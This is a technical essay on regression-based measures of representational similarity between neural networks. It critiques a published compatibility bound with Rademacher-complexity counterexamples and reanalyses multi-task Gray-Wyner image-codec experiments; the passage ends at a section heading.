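Raw losses depend on the scale of the target. If the unrelated target had a variance of 0.2 instead of 1, its training loss, held-out loss and gap with 1,000 samples would be 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30, the same as for the related pair. Dividing the held-out loss by the target's variance distinguishes the two pairs. The ratio is 2.0 for the unrelated pair and 0.4 for the related one, equivalent to held-out R² values of −1.0 and 0.6.

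Even a normalised score needs a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores are well above zero for independent representations, and that this false similarity grows as the representations get wider relative to the number of samples. Training R² has the same defect, since it averages d/N for unrelated pairs. The paper's correction works for any score. It repeatedly shuffles the pairs, as Armstrong and colleagues did for R², and recomputes the score each time. It then sets observed scores below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to 0, and rescales the rest so that a perfect score remains 1. In the 500-feature example, shuffled pairs have a training R² of around 0.5, so the correction lowers the related pair's score from 0.90 to roughly 0.8, close to the true share of explained variance.

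Any selection step has to be repeated within each shuffle. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For two networks with 32 layers each, that is the highest of 1,024 scores, and it would be inflated even if none of the layers were related. Gröger and colleagues therefore take the maximum over layers within each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows this procedure and shuffles all layers identically, which preserves the relations between layers of the same network.

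#### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the training loss and the held-out loss against the number of samples. For least squares, the training loss rises and the held-out loss falls towards the same limit, the loss of the best linear map, which more data cannot reduce. The generalisation gap is the distance between the two curves. Reporting both curves removes the need to choose between loss and gap, and requires only a few extra fits on subsets of the data.

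The number of samples used to train the networks themselves also matters. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on independent noisy data sets and measured how well near neighbours in one representation predicted near neighbours in the other. This alignment was lowest when the networks had just enough capacity to fit their training data exactly, and it rose again with more data. Networks that performed better on new data were not always more strongly aligned. Regression between two networks should therefore not be used to test how well either generalises on its own task.

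#### Good predictions and distinct models

A low held-out loss shows that Y1 predicts Y2, but many other representations may predict Y2 just as well. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated brain responses from one set of features and compared that set with a rival in which some features had been replaced. Learning weights for the features improved the held-out fit of both sets but did not consistently make it easier to identify the set that had generated the responses. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, similarly found that cross-validated linear prediction distinguished families among 35 vision models less clearly than measures that allow less flexible maps or fit no map.

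#### The supremum for deep networks

The largest gap is manageable to compute for linear maps with a cap on their coefficients. For deep networks, finding it requires a search over all settings of the weights, which can get stuck at a smaller gap. The result is then only a lower bound on C, even with plenty of fresh data for estimating population losses. The related Rademacher complexity is no easier to compute exactly. It is an average over all patterns of random signs, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that this requires 2ᴺ separate optimisations for N samples.

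Even an exact calculation of the uniform gap might be uninformative. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs classification problems in which gradient descent finds classifiers with a very low test error ε. Even when the class is restricted to the classifiers that gradient descent actually returns, the guarantee from the uniform gap still allows an error of more than 1 − ε, close to the worst possible. These examples are specially built, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) leaves open whether explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, would make the guarantee informative. For deep maps between representations, the quantities that a researcher can measure today are the cross-validated loss and the fitted map's gap.

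## The upper bound on the score and the steps of its proof

Because the score is hard to compute for deep networks, de Andrade and colleagues use an upper bound. The bound depends only on the largest Lipschitz constant in the function class, one number for each representation, a cap on the loss and the sample size. Two steps of the proof fail, and for some representations the true score is almost four times the bound. A correct bound exists for linear maps, but it does not depend on how well Y1 predicts Y2.

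### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity uses the random splits of the sample mentioned earlier, and makes them by coin flips. Each sample i receives a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. As Dekel and Huang (2011), in *Linear Hypothesis Classes*, point out, the signs divide the sample into two groups. The signed sum of a map's losses is then its total loss on one group minus its total loss on the other. The complexity is

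Rad = (1/N) E sup over f in F of | Σ εᵢ ‖f(y1ᵢ) − y2ᵢ‖ |,

where E is the average over all sign patterns and the sample stays fixed. The complexity is high if, for most coin flips, the class contains a map with large losses on one group and small losses on the other.

In the circle example, the second network's vectors are the first's turned by 90 degrees. Of the example's three maps, the rotation has a loss of 0 on each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The map that discards b has losses of 0, 1 and 0.8 on these inputs, and the map that changes nothing has a loss of 1.41 on each. Three inputs give eight sign patterns, but reversing every sign leaves the absolute value unchanged, so four are enough.

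| Signs | Signed sum, discarding b | Signed sum, no change | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1.8 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| +, +, − | 0.2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| +, −, + | −0.2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| −, +, + | 1.8 | 1.41 | 1.8 |

The last column averages 2.22, and dividing by the three samples gives a complexity of 0.74. Most of this comes from the map that changes nothing, which would have a complexity of 0.71 by itself, even though its gap is zero on every sample.

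The cause is the absolute value in the definition. Without it, positive and negative sums cancel, and the complexity of any single map is 0. For the three maps together, leaving it out lowers the complexity from 0.74 to 0.38. Maurer (2016) remarks in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* that most applications in machine learning do not need the absolute value, but de Andrade and colleagues keep it.

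### From complexity to the largest gap

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds on the population loss in terms of this complexity. The usual proof uses a second, hypothetical sample of N pairs. Its expected average loss is the population loss, so the expected largest gap is at most the expected largest difference between the two samples' average losses.

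Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th pair of one sample with the i-th pair of the other reverses the sign of the i-th difference but leaves the expectation unchanged. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign. The result splits into two signed sums, one for each sample, and each contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives a factor of 2.

So far, this concerns an average over samples. If the losses lie between 0 and B, replacing one pair in the sample changes the largest gap by at most B/N, so the gap on a particular sample is rarely far from its expected value. Maurer quotes a version of the resulting theorem for losses between 0 and 1. It limits how far the population loss can exceed the sample loss. Rescaling it, and applying it also to B minus the loss, covers gaps in both directions. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least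 1 − δ,

C ≤ 2 Rad + 3B √(ln(4/δ) / (2N)),

where Rad is the version without the absolute value.

This part of the argument loosens the bound only slightly. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, describe Rademacher complexity as a tight bound on the largest gap. The complexity itself is hard to find because it still contains a supremum over all maps.

### Lemma 2 and Theorem 3

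De Andrade and colleagues try to remove that supremum. For each representation they use one number, which we can write as

R(Y1) = (1/N) E ‖Σ εᵢ y1ᵢ‖,

with R(Y2) defined in the same way. It is the average length of the signed mean of the sampled vectors. If r is the root-mean-square length of those vectors, R(Y1) is at most r/√N, because the cross terms in the squared length average to zero over the signs.

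Their Lemma 2 is that if every map in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most μ, then

Rad ≤ μ R(Y1) + R(Y2).

Theorem 3 combines this with the step from complexity to gap. If no loss exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

C ≤ 2[μ R(Y1) + R(Y2)] + B √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

The last term has a slightly smaller constant than the one derived from Maurer's version, a difference that does not matter here.

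In the circle example, R(Y1) and R(Y2) are both 0.53, since rotating vectors does not change their lengths. All three maps have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The right-hand side of the lemma is therefore 1.05, which is larger than the complexity of 0.74, so the inequality holds. With δ = 0.05 and B = 2, the theorem gives an upper bound of 5.2 on a score of 0.04. This bound is uninformative, since no gap could exceed 2, but three samples are too few to test the theorem fairly.

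### The proof of Lemma 2

The proof has four steps. (In the paper, single bars surround some of the vectors. Reading them as lengths is the only way to make sense of those lines.)

1. Write out the definition: Rad = (1/N) E sup | Σ εᵢ ‖f(y1ᵢ) − y2ᵢ‖ |.
2. Remove the norm around each prediction error, and take the length of the whole signed sum instead: Rad ≤ (1/N) E sup ‖Σ εᵢ (f(y1ᵢ) − y2ᵢ)‖.
3. Separate the terms, using the fact that the length of a difference is at most the sum of the lengths: Rad ≤ (1/N) E sup ‖Σ εᵢ f(y1ᵢ)‖ + R(Y2).
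4. Take f out of the remaining supremum in exchange for a factor of μ: Rad ≤ μ R(Y1) + R(Y2).

Separating the terms is correct. R(Y2) needs no supremum because it does not involve f. Removing the norm and removing f both rely on a contraction lemma, for which de Andrade and colleagues cite 2008 lecture notes by Kakade and Tewari. The paper's page in the conference proceedings lists no correction to either step.

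Kakade, in *Rademacher Composition and Linear Prediction*, states the lemma for a fixed function φ from real numbers to real numbers. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, applying it to every value that the maps produce multiplies the complexity by at most L. Neither use of the lemma in the proof has such a function. The norm takes a vector, and f is not fixed, because the supremum over f is taken after the signs are drawn.

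#### Removing the norm

Kakade's proof shows why the restriction to single numbers matters. It removes φ from one sample at a time. Averaging over the two signs of the first sample gives a supremum over two maps, f for the plus sign and f′ for the minus sign, of

φ(f₁) − φ(f′₁) + (terms from the other samples),

where f₁ and f′₁ are the maps' values on the first sample. By the Lipschitz property, the difference of the φ terms is at most L|f₁ − f′₁|. The other terms stay the same if f and f′ trade places, so we may assume that f₁ is the larger value and drop the bars. What remains is the original expression with φ gone from the first sample.

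When f and f′ are vector-valued, the Lipschitz property gives the norm ‖f(y1) − f′(y1)‖. Exchanging f and f′ does not turn this norm into a difference of two separate terms, so the argument fails at this step.

Maurer refutes the general inequality with a counterexample, so a different proof would not work either, even with a larger constant. In the counterexample, the N inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the class contains all linear maps with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The loss is the length of the output, which is the regression loss when y2 is always zero.

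For any pattern of signs, the class contains a projection that keeps the inputs with a plus sign and sends the others to zero. Its signed sum of losses is the number of plus signs, which is N/2 on average, so the complexity is at least 1/2. Removing the norm, however, leaves an expression that is at most 1/√N, because the signed sum of N perpendicular unit vectors has length √N and no map in the class can lengthen it. With 10,000 inputs, the proof would require 0.5 ≤ 0.01. The ratio of the left side to the right grows without limit with N, so no constant factor can repair the step.

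The same idea refutes Theorem 3. Let Y1 have 4,096 features. On each input, one feature, chosen uniformly at random, is 1 and the others are 0. Let y2 always be zero, and take a sample of 400 inputs. The projection that keeps only the features active in the sample has a loss of 1 on every sampled input. On a new input, its loss is 0 unless the active feature was also active in the sample. The probability of that is at most 400/4,096, or about 0.10, so the score is at least 0.90 on every sample.

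Here μ = 1 and B = 1, R(Y1) is at most 0.05, and R(Y2) is 0. With δ = 0.05, the theorem implies that the score is at most 0.24 with a probability of at least 95%, but the score is always above 0.24.

The theorem also fails when Y2 is an exact copy of Y1, a less odd choice than a Y2 that is always zero. The counterexample then uses the projection that discards the sampled features and keeps the others. This projection has a loss of 1 on the sample but predicts perfectly whenever the active feature is not in the sample. The score is again at least 0.90, and the bound, now with B = 2, is 0.47.

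#### Removing the map

The last step of the proof fails for a separate reason, even when the outputs are single numbers. The function class includes the constant maps f(y) = c with |c| ≤ M, because a dense layer whose weights are all zero computes such a map. A constant map gives every input the same output, so μ = 0. If y2 is always zero, the right-hand side of Lemma 2 is 0.

But the loss of the map is |c| on every input. Its signed sum is |c| times the sum of the signs, and the supremum chooses |c| = M. The complexity is

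(M/N) E|Σ εᵢ| ≈ M √(2/(πN)),

by the normal approximation to a sum of coin flips. For N = 100, this is about 0.08M. Leaving out the absolute value halves it, which still contradicts the lemma.

This example is consistent with Theorem 3 because each constant map has the same loss on all inputs, so every gap is zero and so is the score. The projections do refute the theorem.

Excluding constant maps, for example by requiring f(0) = 0, would not make the step valid for Lipschitz functions in general. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 lie 1.41 apart, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can take the values 0.7 and −0.7 on them in any pattern, including one that matches the signs. The complexity of the class of all such functions is therefore at least 0.7, while μ R(Y1) is 1/√N.

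For linear maps without an added constant, the step is correct and needs no contraction lemma. Such a map sends the signed sum of the inputs to the signed sum of the outputs, and because its Lipschitz constant is μ, the output sum is at most μ times as long as the input sum. Removing the norm is then the only error, but it still makes the theorem false.

### Shuffled pairs

Even if an added assumption ruled out these examples and repaired Theorem 3, the bound would still have a serious limitation as a measure of compatibility, because it treats the two representations separately. R(Y1) depends only on the first network's vectors and R(Y2) only on the second's. The cap B covers every combination of a possible y1 with a possible y2, even if no input produces both.

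Shuffling the pairs therefore leaves the bound unchanged. In the circle example, a rotation predicts the second network's vectors perfectly. If we paired the vectors at random, no map could predict anything, and the bound would be the same.

An upper bound can be valid without using the pairing, since it only has to cover the worst case. However, de Andrade and colleagues interpret an increase in the bound as a potential loss of compatibility, and base a further theorem about network depth on it. A pair of networks with a higher upper bound than another pair can still have a lower score, and two pairs with the same bound can have entirely different relations between their representations.

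### A correct bound for linear maps

Maurer also proves an inequality that does hold for vectors. Its main ingredient is a way to replace the length of a vector v by an average of absolute values of single numbers:

‖v‖ ≤ √2 E|Σₖ εₖ vₖ|,

with one random sign for each coordinate. For v = (1, 1), the length is 1.41. The signed sum is 2, 0, 0 or −2, so its average absolute value is 1, and the two sides are equal. No smaller constant than √2 would work.

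With this replacement, Kakade's argument goes through, since exchanging f and f′ now changes the sign of an ordinary number. The price is a factor of √2 and a separate random sign for every coordinate of every sample. If hᵢ is a loss with Lipschitz constant L, which may differ from sample to sample, and fₖ is the k-th output of f, then

E sup Σᵢ εᵢ hᵢ(f(y1ᵢ)) ≤ √2 L E sup Σᵢ Σₖ εᵢₖ fₖ(y1ᵢ).

The regression loss fits this form. For sample i, hᵢ(v) = ‖v − y2ᵢ‖, and moving v by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance, so L = 1.

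Now let the class contain all linear maps W whose Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, is at most μ. Let D2 be the number of features in Y2, and let wₖ be the row of coefficients that predicts feature k. The double sum on the right is

Σₖ wₖ · (Σᵢ εᵢₖ y1ᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest value over the class is μ times the square root of

Σₖ ‖Σᵢ εᵢₖ y1ᵢ‖².

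Averaging over the signs removes the cross terms, so each of the D2 squared lengths has a mean of Σᵢ ‖y1ᵢ‖², which equals N r². The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The expected supremum is therefore at most μ r √(D2 N), and after we divide by N and restore the factor of √2,

Rad ≤ √2 μ √D2 r / √N.

For μ = 1, r = 1, D2 = 100 and N = 10,000, this is about 0.14. If all vectors in both representations have length 1, the loss is at most 2. With δ = 0.05, the score is at most 2 × 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.37. For comparison, always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

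The bound on the complexity does not depend on the values of Y2, because they only shift the point from which the distance in each loss is measured, and a shift does not change a Lipschitz constant. The final bound on the score depends on Y2 only through its number of features and the cap on the loss. For example, with 100 features and length 1, the bound is 0.37 whether Y2 is a copy of Y1, random noise or a constant vector. The formula is therefore useful for judging how many samples a regression needs, but not for finding out which representations are compatible.

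#### The cost of the Frobenius norm

A linear map's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its Lipschitz constant and can be much larger. A rotation in 100 dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 10. To include rotations, we have to set μ = 10, which raises the bound on the complexity from 0.14 to 1.4. Doubling that gives a bound above 2 on the score, which is useless when no loss exceeds 2. Lowering the complexity bound back to 0.14 would take a million samples instead of 10,000, or about 1.7 billion for representations with 4,096 features.

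The projections that refute Theorem 3 show why the stricter norm is necessary. The projection that keeps 400 features has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a Frobenius norm of about 20. A cap on the Lipschitz constant limits how much the map stretches each direction, but not how many directions it uses. With enough directions, the map can treat each sampled input separately.

#### The cost of many outputs

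For a single output, the ordinary contraction lemma applies, and Kakade's bound for linear predictors gives a complexity of at most μ r/√N. With μ = r = 1 and 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.01, so going from one output to 100 with the same overall limit on the coefficients makes the bound 14 times larger.

Some of this increase may come from the method of proof. Foster and Rakhlin give an example from K-means clustering, which represents data by K centres and measures each point's distance from the nearest one. Maurer's inequality gives a bound for this problem that grows in proportion to K, although the best possible rate is roughly √K.

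Foster and Rakhlin prove a sharper inequality for losses that change by no more than the largest change in any single output. In a regression, such a loss would measure a prediction's largest error in any coordinate instead of its straight-line distance from the target. If each of 100 outputs has its own coefficient cap of 1, Maurer's inequality bounds the complexity by 1.4, while the leading part of Foster and Rakhlin's bound is 0.1. But their bound also contains an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor, which is about 10 at this sample size, so the advantage would only become clear with many more outputs. For the straight-line distance that de Andrade and colleagues use, Foster and Rakhlin's version of the inequality does no better than Maurer's.

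### Bounds for deep networks

For deep maps, the correct counterparts of Lemma 2 use the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, bound the complexity of a ReLU network with one output by r/√N, times the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, times a factor that grows with the square root of the depth. A rotation in 100 dimensions has Frobenius norm 10, so ten such layers multiply the bound by ten billion, even though rotations don't change a vector's length.

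Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, avoid most of this growth. They multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, which gives 1 for the ten rotations, and then multiply by a correction for how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix. With zero as the reference, the correction for the ten rotations is about 3,200. For vectors of length 1 and 10,000 samples, the bound is still around 32, before constants and logarithmic factors. A reference matrix close to the trained weights would lower it, but the reference must be chosen before training, without looking at the data. These bounds also rely on uniform convergence, which Nagarajan and Kolter showed can fail badly for networks trained by gradient descent.

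A researcher with 10,000 pairs can learn more by fitting the network on 8,000 of them and testing it on the other 2,000. If the losses lie between 0 and 2, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, implies that the held-out loss is within about 0.06 of the population loss with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any depth and any weights, provided that the 2,000 pairs were not used in the fitting. Unlike the bounds above, the held-out loss depends on the actual pairing of Y1 with Y2.

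## Network depth, shared layers and the image-coding experiments

De Andrade and colleagues introduced the score to explain a result in image coding. One encoder design seemed to need fewer bits than two others, and they attributed this partly to the layers its representations share. They argue that shared layers lower the upper bound on the score, and that the representations are therefore more compatible and easier to use together.

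### The codec and its three encoders

Suppose a camera sends street scenes to a device that labels every pixel by type of object and also estimates distances. Both tasks depend on where the cars are. Two independent codecs would send that information twice. A single codec for both tasks would send it once, but a device that only estimates distances would also receive the information needed only for labelling.

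The Gray-Wyner network, which Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner described in 1974, is a compromise in which the encoder produces one common representation and two private ones. The decoder for each task uses the common representation and its own private one. The transmit rate is the total number of bits in all three representations. The receive rate counts the common bits twice, because two devices, each performing one task, both receive them.

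A codec usually cannot minimise both rates, because the information that two tasks share is hard to separate from the rest. De Andrade and colleagues therefore put a price β on common bits during training. Setting β = 1 targets the transmit rate, β = 2 targets the receive rate, and β = 3/2 gives them equal weight. They compared three encoders:

- **Separated** has three networks, one for each representation.
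- **Combined** has one network and splits its output into three parts.
- **Shared**, the design they propose, has two networks, one for each task. Each network's output contains a private representation and a copy of the common one. The codec merges the two copies number by number, keeping a value where they agree and writing zero where they differ. An extra loss term pushes the copies to agree.

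Despite the name, representations in the Shared encoder have fewer layers in common than those in the Combined one.

All three codecs also contain entropy models, which predict the numbers to be coded. The better the prediction, the fewer bits a number needs. The entropy models for the private representations take the common representation as input, so any part of a private representation that they can predict from it needs few bits.

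### How the bound grows with depth

The networks in these encoders consist mainly of residual layers, which compute x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, two inputs at distance d end up at most d + γd apart, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + γ. Lipschitz constants multiply along a chain of layers, so L such layers stretch distances by a factor of at most (1 + γ)^L.

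Theorem 4 applies this to two residual networks, with L1 and L2 layers, that turn the same input X into Y1 and Y2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C ≤ 2[μ(1 + γ)^L1 + (1 + γ)^L2] R(X) + B √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

As before, μ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the maps from Y1 to Y2, B is an upper bound on the loss, and R(X) is the average length of the mean of the sampled inputs after each input is given a random sign. If γ = 0.5, the factor (1 + γ)^L is 1.5 for one layer, 7.6 for five and about 38 for nine. For images, de Andrade and colleagues used encoder networks with nine residual blocks each.

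The theorem has the same faults as Theorem 3. When γ = 0, both networks return their input unchanged, and the bound reduces to the earlier bound for two identical representations, which the true score can exceed.

Replacing R(Y1) with (1 + γ)^L1 R(X) introduces another error. A layer can add the same constant vector to every input, which leaves distances between them unchanged but can make R(Y1) larger. Assuming that each network maps zero to zero fixes this. Each output is then at most (1 + γ)^L1 times as long as its input, so R(Y1) is at most (1 + γ)^L1 r/√N, where r is the root-mean-square length of the inputs.

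The codec does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It rounds its representations to whole numbers before coding them, and rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart but round to 0 and 1. For images, the encoder also contains convolutional layers that shrink the picture and have no residual connection. The theorem also caps the weights of each convolution kernel separately, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer adds up the results from all its input channels, which can raise its Lipschitz constant by a factor as large as the number of channels.

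### A higher bound with a lower score

De Andrade and colleagues conclude from Theorem 4 that compatibility decreases with depth whenever γ is not zero. But the theorem only gives an upper bound, and the score can fall while the bound rises.

In an earlier example, a single feature was 1 or 3 with equal probability, the sample was 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the regression could multiply by any number between −2 and 2. The score for two identical representations was 1.5. If that feature is the input X and every layer of both networks subtracts half of its input, as γ = 0.5 allows, then one layer halves both representations and the score falls to 0.75. After nine layers, the score is about 0.003, although the factor in the bound has risen from 1.5 after one layer to 38.

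If every layer added half of its input instead, the score after nine layers would be about 58. In both cases, the two representations are exact copies of each other at every depth, so the score changes only because their scale changes.

The bound may also grow with depth because of the method of proof. *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) reports complexity bounds that do not depend on the number of layers, for convolutional networks with activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid. De Andrade and colleagues cite this work, but only for the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional layer. Truong studied classification, so these bounds don't carry over directly to regression between representations, but they show that a complexity bound need not grow with depth.

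### The shared trunk

Suppose two representations are parts of the output of one nine-layer network. De Andrade and colleagues treat the output of the eighth layer as the new input X. Only one layer then remains between X and the representations, so the factor for each drops from 38 to 1.5. From this they infer that representations sharing most of their layers are more compatible.

But the bound also contains R(X), where X is the image. With eight shared layers, their output H replaces X as the input, so this term becomes R(H). The lemma used for the separate networks also applies to the shared layers, and gives R(H) ≤ 1.5⁸ R(X), or about 25.6 R(X).

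| | Two separate nine-layer networks | Eight shared layers, then one |
|---|---|---|
| Input used in the theorem | The image, X | The trunk's output, H |
| Factor for the remaining layers | 38.4 | 1.5 |
| Complexity of that input | R(X) | At most 25.6 R(X) |
| Product | 38.4 R(X) | At most 38.4 R(X) |

The bound in terms of the image is the same with or without shared layers, because sharing moves the stretching by the eight layers from one factor to another.

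R(H) can be measured and might be far below 25.6 R(X). But R(Y1) and R(Y2) can also be measured, even when the networks are separate, and Theorem 3 uses them directly whether the vectors come from one network or two.

Sharing layers does not guarantee that one representation predicts the other. Suppose two networks share a trunk that outputs two independent variables, a and b, and the first network's representation is a while the second's is b. No regression can predict one from the other, even though the networks share the whole trunk. Conversely, two networks with no shared layers could both learn to output a.

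The intuition behind the inference may still be sound. Separately trained networks tend to learn different coordinate systems, as the rotations between copies of Pythia-70m showed. Shared layers could keep two representations in related coordinates, so a decoder that uses both might have less to learn. But this is a hypothesis about training, and Theorem 4 does not support it.

### The synthetic experiment

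De Andrade and colleagues compared the three encoders on artificial data. Each input consisted of two 64 × 64 grids of whole numbers from −4 to 4, and some numbers were copies of others. On average, the two grids together contained 3.3 bits per position and shared 1.32 bits. Each task was to predict a fixed linear function of one of the grids, scored by root-mean-square error.

A setting η controlled the trade-off between bits and errors, and higher values gave more compression. At η = 0.1, the three encoders had fairly similar errors. The table gives transmit rates in bits per position, with the errors on the two tasks in brackets.

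| β | Shared | Separated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.651 (0.128, 0.126) | 4.957 (0.129, 0.128) | 4.904 (0.131, 0.131) |
| 3/2 | 4.505 (0.137, 0.136) | 4.774 (0.143, 0.145) | 4.779 (0.137, 0.137) |
| 2 | 4.388 (0.143, 0.147) | 4.397 (0.160, 0.166) | 4.697 (0.137, 0.138) |

For β = 1, the Shared encoder used 6% fewer bits than Separated and 5% fewer than Combined, with slightly lower errors than either. For β = 3/2, it used 6% fewer bits than Combined with nearly the same errors. For β = 2, it matched Separated's rate with lower errors. The comparison with Combined at β = 2 is unclear because Shared had a lower rate but higher errors.

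At lower errors, the order reverses. For β = 1, Shared needed 10.444 bits to reach errors of 0.042 and 0.041, whereas Separated reached 0.042 on both tasks with 9.154 bits. For β = 3/2, Shared used 10.141 bits for errors of 0.043, and Combined used 9.009 bits for errors of 0.044. These comparisons pair different values of η, but users care about the rate at a given error. De Andrade and colleagues' claim that Shared outperforms the other two for every β they tried is therefore too broad.

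At the other end, with errors around 0.445 and β = 1, linear interpolation between Shared's two nearest points gives about 0.63 bits, compared with 0.65 for Separated and 0.77 for Combined. The paper reports one value per setting and no spread across training runs, so differences of a few per cent could be noise.

#### The average rate differences

The averages over the whole range look much more decisive. De Andrade and colleagues compared the other codecs with a Joint codec, which sends a single representation for both tasks. For β = 1, Shared needed 10.42% more bits than Joint on average, Separated 71.07% more and Combined 87.55% more. Separated would then need about 55% more bits than Shared, and Combined about 70% more, which is ten times the differences in the first row of the table.

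These averages are Bjøntegaard rates, which come from fitting a curve to each codec's few points and averaging the distance between the curves. For β = 1, none of the three encoders has a point between errors of about 0.13 and 0.40, a gap that covers most of the range. The shape of the fitted curves there probably accounts for much of the difference.

#### Compatibility as an explanation

Combined came last of the three encoders by the Bjøntegaard rates, though it should have come first if compatibility alone determined the rate, since its representations share the most layers. De Andrade and colleagues' explanation is that sharing so many layers also forces the private representations to contain similar information. That may be correct, but the two effects oppose each other and their sizes are unknown, so the theory could fit almost any order of the three encoders.

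The training data raise a more serious doubt. De Andrade and colleagues generated new samples throughout training, in 1,000 batches of 100 per epoch, for up to 100 epochs. The codec was therefore trained on up to 10 million different inputs, with no fixed sample to overfit. The compatibility score for a fixed class of capped maps tends to zero as the sample grows, so it cannot explain a difference between encoders that persists with practically unlimited data. Such a difference may instead come from how well the common representation predicts the private ones, or how easily each encoder trains.

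The experiment gives better evidence for the common channel itself. The Independent codec uses a separate representation for each task, with nothing shared. With η = 0.01, it used 10.471 bits for errors of 0.046 and 0.048. The Shared codec, with β = 1, reached the same errors with 8.371 bits, a saving of 20%. The Separated codec also used fewer bits than the Independent codec, 9.154, and had lower errors, so the saving does not depend on sharing layers.

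### The vision experiments

For real images, de Andrade and colleagues compared the Shared encoder only with the Joint and Independent codecs. They used three pairs of tasks:

- pixel labelling and depth estimation on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes
- object detection and keypoint detection (finding points such as elbows and knees) on COCO, a set of everyday photographs
- recognising the digit and its colour in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured artificially.

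In one version of the coloured digits, each digit had its own subset of ten colours, so digit and colour were partly related. The table uses this version and pairs results that have nearly equal accuracy on both tasks.

| Tasks | Shared | Independent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and depth, Cityscapes | 0.945 bits per pixel | 2.295 bits per pixel | 59% |
| Objects and keypoints, COCO | 2.326 bits per pixel | 3.220 bits per pixel | 28% |
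| Digit and colour, MNIST | 25.6 bits per image | 42.9 bits per image | 40% |

The Cityscapes figure is the least certain. Accuracy there hardly changes with the rate, so the saving depends heavily on which points are compared, and another reasonable pairing gives 40%.

De Andrade and colleagues report in their conclusion an average rate change of −81.58% against single-task codecs over the three vision experiments. Taken literally, this figure means the codec would need less than a fifth of the bits, a far larger saving than any in the table.

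A likely explanation is that de Andrade and colleagues averaged differences in percentage points. On Cityscapes, they found that the Independent codec needed 143.69% more bits than Joint, and Shared needed 22.32% more. The difference is 121 points, but Shared saves only 50% of the bits Independent needs (122.32 against 243.69, with Joint as 100). On COCO, Independent needed 77.56% more bits than Joint and Shared 13.16% more, a difference of 64 points but a saving of 36%. An average of 81.58 points across the three datasets would require a difference of about 59 points on the digits, which is plausible.

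A saving of a third to a half is still substantial, and it shows that a common channel is worthwhile for real images. These comparisons do not test whether shared layers help, because they included neither the Separated nor the Combined encoder.

### An experiment that would test the link

De Andrade and colleagues did not measure the compatibility score in any of these experiments. They compared the three encoders only on synthetic data, and that comparison changed several things at once. Separated has three networks, Shared has two and Combined has one, so the encoders differ in capacity as well as in shared layers. Only Shared has two copies of the common representation to merge, and the loss term for this merging can discourage use of the common channel. For the coloured digits, de Andrade and colleagues had to lower β to 0.1 before that channel carried any significant information.

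The 2024 study by de Andrade and Bajić was better controlled in this respect. They kept the architecture fixed and varied only whether training included the reconstruction reward. They then froze each representation and tested how much it helped a second task. With object detection as the first task and image reconstruction as the second, the reward saved 10.3% of the bits. As a control, they also replaced the first representation with zeros, which shows how many bits the second task needs without it.

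The same approach could test the 2026 explanation. An experimenter would build encoders in which every representation passes through nine layers, vary the number of shared layers from zero to eight, and adjust the widths to keep the total number of weights equal. Each version would need several training runs to distinguish a 5% difference from noise. After freezing the encoders, the experimenter would scale all features to the same variance and fit maps from the common representation to each private one on a fixed number of images. The experimenter would then record the held-out loss, the fitted map's generalisation gap, an estimate of C for a class of maps with capped weights, and the transmit rate at a given task error.

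If de Andrade and colleagues are right, C should fall as the number of shared layers rises, and encoders with a lower C should need fewer bits even when their held-out losses are equal. If the transmit rate instead follows the held-out loss and including C does not improve the prediction, then the benefit of shared layers comes from how well one representation predicts another, and the generalisation gap does not explain it.

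## How the class of allowed maps changes the result

The class of allowed maps limits how well a regression can predict one representation from another. For example, the same pair of networks can have a high loss when the regression may only reorder neurons, but zero loss when it may use any linear map.

Differences that the allowed maps can undo do not affect the lowest loss. Suppose we replace the first network's vectors y1 with My1, where M is an invertible matrix. If the class contains all linear maps, the lowest loss stays the same, because for every map f the class also contains f ∘ M⁻¹, which makes the same predictions from My1 as f makes from y1. If the class contains only rotations, this argument works only when M is also a rotation.

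### Five classes on one example

Suppose the first network has two independent standard normal features, a and b. The table lists the lowest population loss in each class of maps for six possible second networks. The loss is the squared error divided by the total variance of the second network's features, so always predicting the mean gives a loss of 1. Rotations include reflections.

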